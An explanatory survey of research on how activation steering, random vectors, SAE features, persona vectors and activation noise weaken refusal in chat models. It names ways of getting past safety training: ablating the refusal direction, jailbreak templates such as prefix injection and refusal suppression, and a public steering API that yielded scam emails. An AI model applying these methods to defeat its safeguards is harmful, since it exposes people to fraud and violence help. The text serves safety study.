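# How activation steering weakens refusal and other safety behavior in language models

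## What is activation steering, and how is a loss of refusal measured?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior while the model runs. A developer adds a vector to the values the model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, so the model needs no retraining. A suitable vector makes the model more flattering, for example, or keeps it to a fixed output format. The method needs only a small set of examples, and researchers have used it to reduce bias and to personalize answers.

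Most chat models have also had safety training, which makes them refuse requests for help with things like fraud and violence. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that steering can weaken this refusal, even with a vector that represents something harmless. Their results depend on what they add to the model and how they judge whether an answer is harmful, and both differ between studies.

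### The steering rule

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The six models that Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* have between 28 and 64 of them. Each token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention step adds information from the tokens so far, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds the result of processing the token by itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on the i-th token as

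x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a change at one layer reaches all later layers, though they may transform or partly cancel it.

Steering is one more addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream of one token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. The steering vector has as many entries as h and is the same for every token. The later layers use h′ in place of h. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. When the vector represents refusal, as in the experiments of *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a positive α makes refusal more likely and a negative α makes compliance more likely.

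The rule doesn't specify which layer to add the vector to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tried layers at a third, a half and two thirds of the model's depth and used the halfway layer by default. Li and colleagues first tested all layers on harmless prompts to find the range where steering changed behavior most. Within that range, they chose layer 14 of 32 in Meta's Llama-2-7B and layer 46 of 64 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

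Research groups also differ on which tokens to steer. Korznikov and colleagues steer both the prompt and the answer, but skip the special tokens that mark the start of a text or of a speaker's turn, because this made the output more coherent. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steer every token position. Li and colleagues describe their procedure in two ways, once as steering the prompt tokens and once as steering all positions after the prompt, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports an experiment that steers only the first token of the response, whereas the usual practice for refusal is to steer every token at low strength.

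The units of α also vary, so the same strength can mean very different amounts of steering in different papers. Korznikov and colleagues give v a length of 1 and set α = c·μ, where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer and c runs from 0.25 to 2. At c = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. Li and colleagues keep the vector at its natural length and multiply it by values from −1.5 to 1.5. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) recompute the strength of one of their vectors at every token so that the component of h along that vector always reaches a preset target.

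### Where the vectors come from

Contrastive vectors are the most common. The researcher collects examples with a trait and matching examples without it, runs the model on both, and averages the difference. In the version called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Li and colleagues use, the examples are multiple-choice questions:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(p, y₊) − h(p, y₋)]

D is the set of questions, p is a question, y₊ is the answer letter that shows the trait, y₋ is the letter that shows its opposite, and h is the residual stream at that letter's token. The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common and leaves the trait, along with anything else that differs in the same way across the pairs. Xiong and colleagues apply the same idea to output format. They take queries with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and average the difference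 in activations at the last token of the input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without any such pairs. It is a separate network that researchers train to take an activation x apart and rebuild it:

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

The code z has far more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero, so only a few are active at a time. Training with this constraint leads many entries to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Python code. Each entry has a corresponding column of W_d, called an SAE feature, which is a direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction strengthens the corresponding concept. Korznikov and colleagues took their features from an autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

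They also used random vectors of length 1, with every direction equally likely. These vectors represent no particular concept, so no developer would deploy one, but they serve as a control. If a random vector weakens refusal as much as a meaningful one of the same length, the meaning is probably not the cause.

### How refusal arises, and the refusal direction

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one afterwards, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies harmful requests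 and declines them. Li and colleagues point out that the training suppresses the ability to give harmful answers but does not erase it. So refusal depends on a computation that the model repeats for each prompt, in the same residual stream that steering alters.

According to Xiong and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety behavior. Steering was often presented as a more precise alternative to fine-tuning. Goyal and Daumé (2026) describe it that way in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, then test whether the description is accurate.

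To find out how a model represents refusal, Arditi and colleagues built a contrastive vector from requests:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute candidate directions, one for each combination of layer and chat-template token after the user's instruction. The refusal direction is the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate validation requests while changing other behavior little. The paper repeated this procedure for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

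Adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to name the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. For the opposite test they removed the direction from every activation, at all layers and tokens:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Before this intervention the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction gone they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. Whether an ordinary steering vector weakens refusal because it happens to point against r is a different question, and a disputed one.

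### Counting harmful answers

The simplest measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of direct requests for something harmful that get a harmful answer. Korznikov and colleagues average this rate over many steering vectors as well as many requests, so a low average can hide individual vectors with much higher rates.

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request with wording meant to defeat refusal, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these prompts that get a harmful answer. The ASR depends on both the model and the attack. Li and colleagues use fixed templates, such as one that forbids apologies. Xiong and colleagues use programs that keep rewriting the request in response to the steered model's replies, which is a much harder test. Both groups also report an ASR for plain requests, which they call "prompt-only" and "benchmark-only", so a reader has to check whether a figure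 is for plain requests or jailbreak prompts.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It is needed because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the other two measures. Li and Kasneci measure it on 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set for detecting exaggerated refusal. Goyal and Daumé give a typical example of a harmless request that a model might wrongly refuse, a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play.

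Most of the harmful requests come from two collections, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so a request to plan a fake charity is matched with a question about businesses that have misused donations. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories. Of these, 110 involve images. The other 400 are text behaviors: 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a passage of context and 100 for copyrighted material. Xiong and colleagues test on 400 HarmBench requests, while Korznikov and colleagues and both Munich papers, by Li and colleagues and by Li and Kasneci, use JailbreakBench. Because a quarter of HarmBench's text behaviors concern copyright, rates on the two collections are not directly comparable.

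An experiment with 1,000 vectors and 100 requests yields 100,000 answers, too many to read. A second language model, the judge, therefore receives each request with its answer and returns a label. Older work often searched the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a success for the attacker. Chao and colleagues compared that method and five judge models with the majority vote of three human experts, on 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers and 100 harmless examples:

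| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers labeled harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The steering studies use different judges. Xiong and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier, which tends to label answers harmful when experts judged them safe, so their rates may be too high. This affects the comparison between a steered and an unsteered model less, because the same judge labels both, as long as steering does not change how often the judge is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues use Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the judge and had people check 100 answers it had labeled harmful; 6 were in fact safe. They did not check answers it had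 labeled safe, so the number of harmful answers it missed is unknown. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum answer length can also change the ASR, by up to 30% under phrase matching, and fixed it at 512 tokens.

A strong enough steering vector makes the model's answers repetitive or nonsensical. Phrase matching would record such an answer as harmful because it contains no refusal, even though nobody could use it to do harm. If incoherent answers counted, a researcher could appear to break any model's safety just by increasing the steering strength.

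Korznikov and colleagues tell their judge to label all incoherent answers safe. Li and colleagues give theirs a third label, non-comprehensible, and leave those answers out:

ASR = jailbroken answers / (all answers − non-comprehensible answers)

Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are harmful and another 20 are gibberish. The harmful rate is 20% if the gibberish is counted in the total and 25% if it is excluded. The difference is small for Li and colleagues, who found fewer than 5% incomprehensible answers in 99.8% of their result files. With either calculation, a falling rate at very high steering strength may mean only that the model's answers have stopped making sense.

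### Attack or side effect

The vectors in papers on steering and safety serve different purposes. Some researchers build a vector, or remove the refusal direction, to stop a model from refusing. These experiments help explain how refusal works, but they cannot show that refusal weakens as a side effect of steering, because the loss of refusal was intended.

A developer may instead want to reduce false refusals, so that the model answers the question about the prop knife but still declines to help with a real weapon. Goyal and Daumé study vectors with this aim, as do Xiong and colleagues, who paired harmless instructions with the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant answer and extracted the direction that separates the two. Any loss of refusal on harmful requests is then a side effect. Goyal and Daumé check for it separately on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak prompts, since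 a vector may preserve refusal of the former but weaken refusal of the latter.

The JSON vector, the character-trait vectors of Li and colleagues, most SAE features and the random directions are not meant to affect refusal, so any change in refusal they cause is a side effect.

The literature does not always distinguish attacks from steering that weakens refusal by accident. Xiong and colleagues class the work of Korznikov and colleagues as steering from an attacker's point of view, though most of the vectors in that work are random directions or ordinary SAE features that nobody designed as attacks. Korznikov and colleagues do also test an attack, using a vector that combines random directions chosen because they broke refusal. Because of that selection, the vector's success rate does not estimate how often a developer would weaken refusal by accident.

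## Do random directions and harmless concepts make a model answer harmful requests?

Korznikov and colleagues steered chat models with thousands of random directions and SAE features and counted how often the models gave harmful answers. Both kinds of vector weakened refusal. The average rates of harmful answers in the main experiment were below 5%, but the same models had refused every request without steering.

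### How the experiment worked

Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiment on three models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3-7B. They tested 1,000 random vectors on each model, adding them at the middle layer. On Llama they also tested 1,000 of Goodfire's sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, at layer 19 of 32. They tested every vector on all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

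The models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The same vector and request therefore always give the same answer, and any difference from the unsteered answer must come from the vector. Without steering, none of the 100 requests got a harmful answer. The unsteered models may still comply occasionally in ordinary use, because chat services usually pick tokens with some randomness.

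To choose the steering strength, the researchers first measured how much steering lowered each model's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then used 0.75 times the average activation length for Llama and 0.5 times for the other two models. At 0.75, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%.

These are still large changes to the residual stream. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given activation. Adding one at a strength of 0.75 therefore makes the activation about 25% longer and turns it by about 37 degrees. Llama does surprisingly well on exam questions after such a shift, but MMLU may not detect damage that appears in longer texts, because each question needs only a single letter as its answer.

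Korznikov and colleagues checked the judge, Qwen3-8B, against human reviewers. For each of the 100 requests, they took one answer that a Llama model gave under random steering and that the judge had labeled harmful. The reviewers found 94 of these answers harmful, a precision of 94%. At least 94 of the requests therefore got a harmful answer under some random vector, though possibly at a higher strength than in the main experiment. If the same precision held for all answers, a measured rate of 4.6% would correspond to about 4.3%. The check did not cover Qwen2.5, Falcon or the SAE features.

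### What an average of 4.6% means

Random vectors made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. SAE features on Llama also reached 4.6%.

The rates varied widely between categories of harm. Llama complied with requests in the fraud and deception category 13% of the time, but with those on sexual content and economic harm 0.1% of the time. JailbreakBench has ten requests per category, so fraud accounts for about 1,300 of Llama's roughly 4,600 harmful answers, and economic harm for about ten. Severity doesn't seem to explain the gap. The fraud category includes a request for a plan to post fake customer reviews, and the economic harm category includes one to encourage somebody to gamble away their savings. With only ten requests in each category, a few that the model readily answers can raise a category's rate, so a different collection of requests could give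 a noticeably different overall rate, even with the same models and vectors.

The average also combines strong and weak vectors. A rate of 4.6% means that a random vector made the model give harmful answers to 4.6 of the 100 requests on average. On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors led to harmful answers on at least five requests.

The average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who deploys a single vector, which may make the model answer none of the harmful requests or dozens of them. A small test can easily miss the problem. If a vector makes the model answer five of 100 harmful requests, and the developer tests ten of the 100 at random, there is a 58% chance that the model will refuse all ten.

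### Features with harmless labels

Of the 1,000 SAE features, 817 broke at least one request and 353 broke at least five. The strongest broke 35.

These counts imply that some features are much more harmful than others. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of breaking each request, independently of the rest, about 99% of features would break at least one request, about 49% would break at least five, and a feature that broke 35 would be almost impossible. The actual shares were 82% for at least one request and 35% for at least five. The counts also imply that the 353 features that broke five or more requests produced between 60% and 90% of all the harmful answers.

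Goodfire's labels, which briefly describe the concept each feature represents, did not indicate which features would make the model answer harmful requests. The feature that made it answer 35 of them was labeled "modal verbs" (words such as "can" and "should"). Other features with strong effects had labels such as "brand identity", "physical positioning" and "technical implementations". In one example, Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with a feature for Portuguese. The model began to write in Portuguese, as intended, but also answered a harmful request that it had refused before.

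A feature's label summarizes the text in which the feature is active. Developers can't use the label to predict what the model will do when they add the feature at three quarters of the length of a normal activation, which may be far more than the model ever produces by itself. Random directions had the same average effect as features, so the concept behind a feature probably contributes little to the loss of refusal.

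In a preliminary test with a single request, about making a bomb, Korznikov and colleagues report that SAE features gave compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors at the same layer and strength. Over all 100 requests, the text of the paper gives 4.6% for both, but one figure caption gives a range of 4.5% to 5.6% for Llama, which would allow a difference of about one point.

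Even the equal averages don't show that SAE features and random vectors are equally harmful, because the researchers added the SAE features at layer 19 and the random vectors at layer 16, the middle layer. In their tests with random vectors, later layers were less sensitive. SAE features might therefore be somewhat more harmful than random vectors at the same layer, but showing this would require testing both at one layer with all 100 requests.

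### Why one success hardly predicts another

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a vector that breaks one request is more likely to break others. For the three most vulnerable and three most resistant categories, they took all features that broke at least one request in one category and calculated the probability that such a feature would also break a randomly chosen request in another. This probability was often barely higher than the second category's ordinary rate.

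If success on economic harm requests were unrelated to success on fraud requests, for example, a feature that made the model answer an economic harm request would work on a given fraud request 13% of the time, the same as any other feature. A feature that worked on a fraud request would work on a given economic harm request 0.1% of the time. The real results were close to this pattern, except that features that worked on requests in resistant categories were slightly more likely to work on those in vulnerable ones. This fits the counts above, since a feature that is strong in general will succeed more often in every category.

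Whether the model complies thus depends mostly on the pairing of vector and request. One possible reason is that each request produces different activations, so the same vector could shift one request's activations into a region where the model complies and leave another's where it still refuses. The probabilities are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

The individual vectors seem to share a weak effect, because a combination of random vectors that had each made the model answer the same harmful request also made it answer many others.

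Harmful vectors are hard to find in advance because a vector's effect on one request poorly predicts its effect on others. A vector that passes a test on fraud may still make the model answer requests about malware, so a developer can't identify harmful vectors by testing one notorious request.

### A test on a public steering service

The researchers chose the settings in the experiments so far. To test whether a customer could run into the same problem, Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's public API, which let users steer Llama-3.1-8B with SAE features. They selected the "brand identity" feature, which a company might reasonably use to control its writing style, and kept the service's default steering settings.

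The steered model answered harmful requests in two characteristic ways. It sometimes opened with a disclaimer and then complied. For example, when asked for a scam email, it began with a note that it would not write one, then wrote one. Other times, it presented the harmful content as part of a story or hypothetical scenario.

Both patterns can mislead an automatic judge. A program that looks for refusal phrases could count the first kind of answer as a refusal because of its opening sentence. The instructions for the judge, Qwen3-8B, avoid this error by telling it to ignore disclaimers and decide only whether the answer contains harmful content that serves the request.

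The paper shows five such answers. They prove that the failure can happen on a public service with its default settings. They don't show how often it happens or how risky a typical feature would be, because the researchers picked a feature they already knew was among the most effective.

### Why the two versions give different numbers

All the main results above come from the second version of the paper, from February 2026. The first version, from September 2025, gave much higher figures:

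| Result | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Range given for random vectors | 2–27% | 1–13% |
| Random vectors on Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 3.8% |
| SAE features on Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 4.6% |
| Requests broken by the strongest SAE feature | 49 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Random vectors that broke at least five requests on Llama | 830 of 1,000 | 387 of 1,000 |

Weaker steering probably explains much of the drop. In an appendix to the first version, Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors at a strength of 2.0 on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen, a third of the way through each model. At 2.0, the added vector is twice as long as a typical activation. The main experiment in the second version uses strengths of 0.75 and 0.5 at the middle layer, which the researchers chose because the models still did well on MMLU. Because the layer also changed, the two effects can't be separated exactly. Both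 versions use Qwen3-8B as the judge and report the same precision for it, so the judge can't be the cause of the drop.

The lower figures are more relevant to a developer, who would have little use for a vector that badly damages the model's other abilities. Korznikov and colleagues' abstract on the website of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference also gives the range as 1–13%. This range covers different models and prompts, so its upper end is not typical. For example, 13% is the rate on Llama for fraud alone.

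In the second version, the text reports 353 SAE features that broke at least five requests, but a figure caption reports 668. The caption is probably left over from the first version. The lower number fits the other results much better, because features broke an average of 4.6 requests each. Even if all the features were equally strong, only about half would reach five, and the real features differed a great deal.

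The paper's claim about SAE features also became weaker. The first version's conclusion called them "even more dangerous" than random vectors, but the second version's abstract describes their potential for harm as "comparable". The results for all 100 requests support the second wording.

### Random noise that changes at every step

A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, tested a different kind of disturbance. They added random noise to the activations at every layer and drew new noise each time the model ran:

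A′ₗ = Aₗ + εₗ, with εₗ ~ N(0, σ²)

Each number in Aₗ, the activations at layer l, gets its own random change εₗ, which is zero on average and has a typical size of σ. The noise has no fixed direction, so it cannot consistently push the model toward any particular concept.

The harmful requests came from the collection that Arditi and colleagues had used to study the refusal direction. At each noise level, Shahani and Scheutz ran the test 12 times with different random numbers, and a judge model, Llama Guard 2, labeled the answers. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers without noise and the highest average with it:

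| Model | Without noise | Highest average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

The paper's abstract puts the largest increase at 27%, but its detailed results show increases of about 30 percentage points for both Llama models.

These rates are much higher than the 4.6% for random steering vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. Shahani and Scheutz searched for noise levels that clearly changed the rate of harmful answers while the text stayed readable. Their results show that such levels exist for most of the models, but don't measure how often an arbitrary amount of noise weakens refusal.

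They also used a different judge, Llama Guard 2, and warn that it may label incoherent text as harmful, whereas the judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* was instructed to label such text safe. They tried to limit this problem by avoiding very strong noise and checking answers by hand. Qwen2's rate rose to 26% and then fell to 19% at the next noise level, which suggests that its answers were starting to become incoherent.

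Noise levels can't be compared between models either, because Shahani and Scheutz didn't scale σ to the size of each model's activations. A model with larger activations would tolerate more noise for that reason alone. Gemma 2 27B needed a σ of about 1, over 100 times as much as Llama-3.1 8B. Shahani and Scheutz describe the Gemma model as more robust, but its activations may just be larger. The steering experiments avoided this problem by measuring strength relative to the average activation.

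Qwen2.5 7B was the only model for which no noise level worked. As the noise increased, it went from coherent refusals directly to incoherent text or no text. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its safety training protected it, because Alibaba had used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmless answers. But that protection was incomplete, since the same model gave harmful answers in 3.8% of cases when the random vectors were fixed instead of changing. One model is also weak evidence that a training method helps, especially since Qwen2.5 differed from Qwen2 in its training data and architecture too.

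### Does noise damage refusal more than other abilities?

Shahani and Scheutz argue that safety training is fragile because it makes only small changes to a model that has already learned most of what it knows, so noise could erase the refusals without damaging the abilities the model learned earlier. They tested two parts of this argument with mathematics.

The researchers first trained several copies of Gemma 2B on grade-school math problems, some for longer or with more varied problems than others. Without noise, the extra training improved scores, but under strong noise all the copies scored about the same. The researchers expect the same to be true of safety training, but this experiment didn't measure refusal.

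For the second test, they gave 15 competition math problems to a reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They conclude that its reasoning stayed largely intact because it still set up equations and followed a logical order. But while the model solved 4 problems without noise and about as many at σ = 0.006, it solved an average of only 1.8 at 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008. Ordinary Llama-3.1 8B began to lose its refusals in the same range, giving harmful answers 2% of the time at 0.007, 9% at 0.008 and 22% at 0.009. The two models have different weights and the math test was small, but these results give little reason to think that noise damages only refusal and spares difficult reasoning.

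Fixed vectors at moderate strength look more selective, at least on easier tasks. Evidence for this comes from programming as well as MMLU. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares a steering vector for secure code with five random vectors of the same length on Llama-3.1-8B. With the random vectors, the share of programs that worked went from 75.9% to 75.6%, and the share that both worked and were secure went from 49.7% to 49.0%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The experiment didn't include harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether these vectors would have weakened refusal. It does show that a model can seem normal in everyday use under a random vector, so a developer who checked only the quality of its code would have no reason to look further.

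### Other evidence that refusal is fragile

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report that safety behavior weakens under noise in the activations, noise in the weights, and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They suggest that safety training may create a sharp boundary between refusing and complying. A small shift could then carry the model across it, even if the shift has nothing to do with harm.

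For changes to the weights, they measure this fragility as

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and f for its error on the safety training task. The vector v is random, ρ sets its size, and E is the average over many vectors. The formula gives the average increase in error after a random change to the weights. Ordinary training lowers f(θ) but doesn't directly control this increase, so a model that refuses reliably after training can become much less reliable after a small change to its weights. Liu and colleagues added a short training stage that measures the error at randomly changed weights, and they report that it made the model's safety behavior more robust. Steering changes activations instead of weights, so the formula applies to it only by analogy.

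*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) also reports that small shifts in a model's activations can produce unsafe answers. Its method measures how much a shift lowers the probability of the model's original response and uses this to find the most vulnerable directions. Korznikov and colleagues group this work with studies of deliberate attacks. Because the method searches for the weakest points, it cannot show how often an ordinary vector would cause harm by accident.

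These experiments support the general finding of *The Rogue Scalpel* that refusal can fail after a disturbance unrelated to the request. They don't confirm its rates, because none of them repeats its experiment, which added one fixed random vector throughout each answer and measured refusal. The independent evidence is more direct for vectors with a practical purpose. Li and colleagues found that their character-trait vectors weakened refusal, and Xiong and colleagues found the same for their vectors for compliance and JSON output.

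## Does steering a persona or character trait weaken refusal?

Steering a character trait can weaken or strengthen refusal, depending on the trait and on whether the developer adds or subtracts its vector. The change is usually small when a user asks directly for something harmful, but it is often much larger when the user puts the request in a simple jailbreak template.

### An audit of nine traits

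Much of the evidence comes from an audit that Li and colleagues published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They steered six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive vectors for sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, hallucination, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, corrigibility (accepting correction), coordination with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Li and colleagues chose these traits because none is explicitly about refusing, though some are undesirable in themselves.

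They ran each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Each request came in three forms: plain, with prefix injection, and with refusal suppression. Prefix injection told the model to begin its answer with a given sentence of agreement. Refusal suppression banned apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

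On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, ASR often rose by more than 30 points. The largest rise in the audit was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. The table shows the average size of the change for each model, in percentage points, across all traits and strengths. Rises and falls count alike, so a large average can reflect stronger refusal as well as weaker refusal.

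| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The average change of two to four points on plain requests is only two to four answers out of 100, from a single run. For the two largest Qwen models, the change was about five to eight times larger with the templates. This is probably because these models refuse plain requests by a wide margin, while a template brings them close to complying, so a small push in either direction changes many answers.

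One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-14B refused a direct request for help with counterfeiting money, both with and without a sycophancy vector at strength 1.5. When the request used either template, the unsteered model still gave no help, but the steered model complied. A developer who tested this vector only on plain requests could have concluded it was safe.

### The self-awareness example

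Li and colleagues open their paper with a larger effect. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% with a self-awareness vector, and 80% when they combined the vector with a simple attack. The trait seems innocuous, and the name of the dataset behind it, "self-awareness-good-text-model", has no apparent connection to harmful requests.

The rise from 4% to 42% is far from typical, however. Steering alone added 38 points, while changes across the audit were usually below 15 points on plain requests and averaged 3.3 points for this model. The example therefore shows roughly how bad the side effect can get, rather than what an ordinary trait vector is likely to do.

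The step to 80% also reflects both steering and the attack template, which can work on an unsteered model too. If steering added at most 57 points anywhere in the audit, the template alone must have succeeded on at least 23% of the requests.

Li and colleagues' detailed results don't fully support their claim that steering did not damage the models in general. They describe scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, as "virtually unchanged", but on MMLU Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained up to 12.3. On TriviaQA, each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to a tenth of a point, under every vector they tried. A vector strong enough to change refusal would normally change at least a few trivia answers, so steering may not have been active in that test. The harmful answers were at least readable, because the judge set aside incomprehensible ones.

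### Why a trait's name is a poor guide

Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the ASR, as one might expect from traits that make a model more agreeable. Other results are harder to explain from what the trait means. Adding the vector for coordination with other AI systems made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, although that trait sounds neutral or slightly worrying. Adding the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made them more resistant, although few developers would want to strengthen that trait.

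Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect. Developers often steer a model away from traits they dislike, which could strengthen or weaken refusal depending on the trait. Subtracting the sycophancy vector should make the model refuse more reliably, but subtracting the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights should make it easier to jailbreak. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far each vector points along the refusal direction, regardless of what the trait means.

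A vector that lowers the ASR isn't necessarily an improvement either. The Qwen models refused harmless requests much more often as Li and colleagues increased the strength of the anti-LGBTQ vector, while the self-awareness vector reduced these false refusals. Both vectors seem to have changed the models' general readiness to refuse, largely regardless of whether a request was harmful. The self-awareness vector was the more dangerous of the two, but a developer who looked only at false refusals would have preferred it.

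In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper mismatch between what a trait means and what steering toward it does. They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They combined these into 25 personas and gave each persona to the model in two main ways, by describing it in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and by steering. They tested with about 380 prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and other collections, and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

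On Llama-3.1-8B, the highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when the researchers described it in words. When they steered the model toward it, the model gave harmful answers to 81.8% of prompts, making this persona the most dangerous, ahead of one that combined Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

Steering still had a much higher rate than prompting, 81.8% compared with 3.8%, after Li, Yang and colleagues adjusted both methods until the persona was equally noticeable in answers to harmless questions. This suggests that the gap isn't simply due to steering expressing the persona more strongly. Another possible cause is the length of the vector. A persona with two traits gets the sum of two vectors, which is usually a bigger push than one. That could explain part of the 81.8%, but not why a persona made of several dark traits scored lower.

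The average over all personas on this model was 61.8%, compared with 3.3% for the unmodified model, and far above any result in the audit of nine traits on plain requests. The researchers steered eight layers at once, so the pushes add up, and they used a different model and judge from the audit. On three newer models, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, steering averaged only 3.5% to 10.8%, and describing the persona in the prompt was more dangerous, at 25% to 32%. The Llama result shows that steering toward a well-behaved persona can greatly weaken refusal, but it doesn't give a rate that applies to other models.

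### Steering what a model infers about its user

The idea that personas and refusal interact predates these audits. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues instead steered the model's picture of the user. They made contrastive vectors from yes-or-no questions about traits such as altruism, curiosity, selfishness and a desire for power, and added or subtracted them at one layer of Llama-2-13B. A vector for people who prefer coffee to tea was the control.

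The model refused every request in the paper's original collection, so another language model reworded the requests to sound less suspicious. The unsteered model answered or began to answer 39% of 100 reworded requests. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, while the best vector aimed directly at refusal raised it to only about 42%. The paper reports these gains as 35% and 7.7%, relative to the unsteered rate. The absolute gains are about 13 and 3 percentage points.

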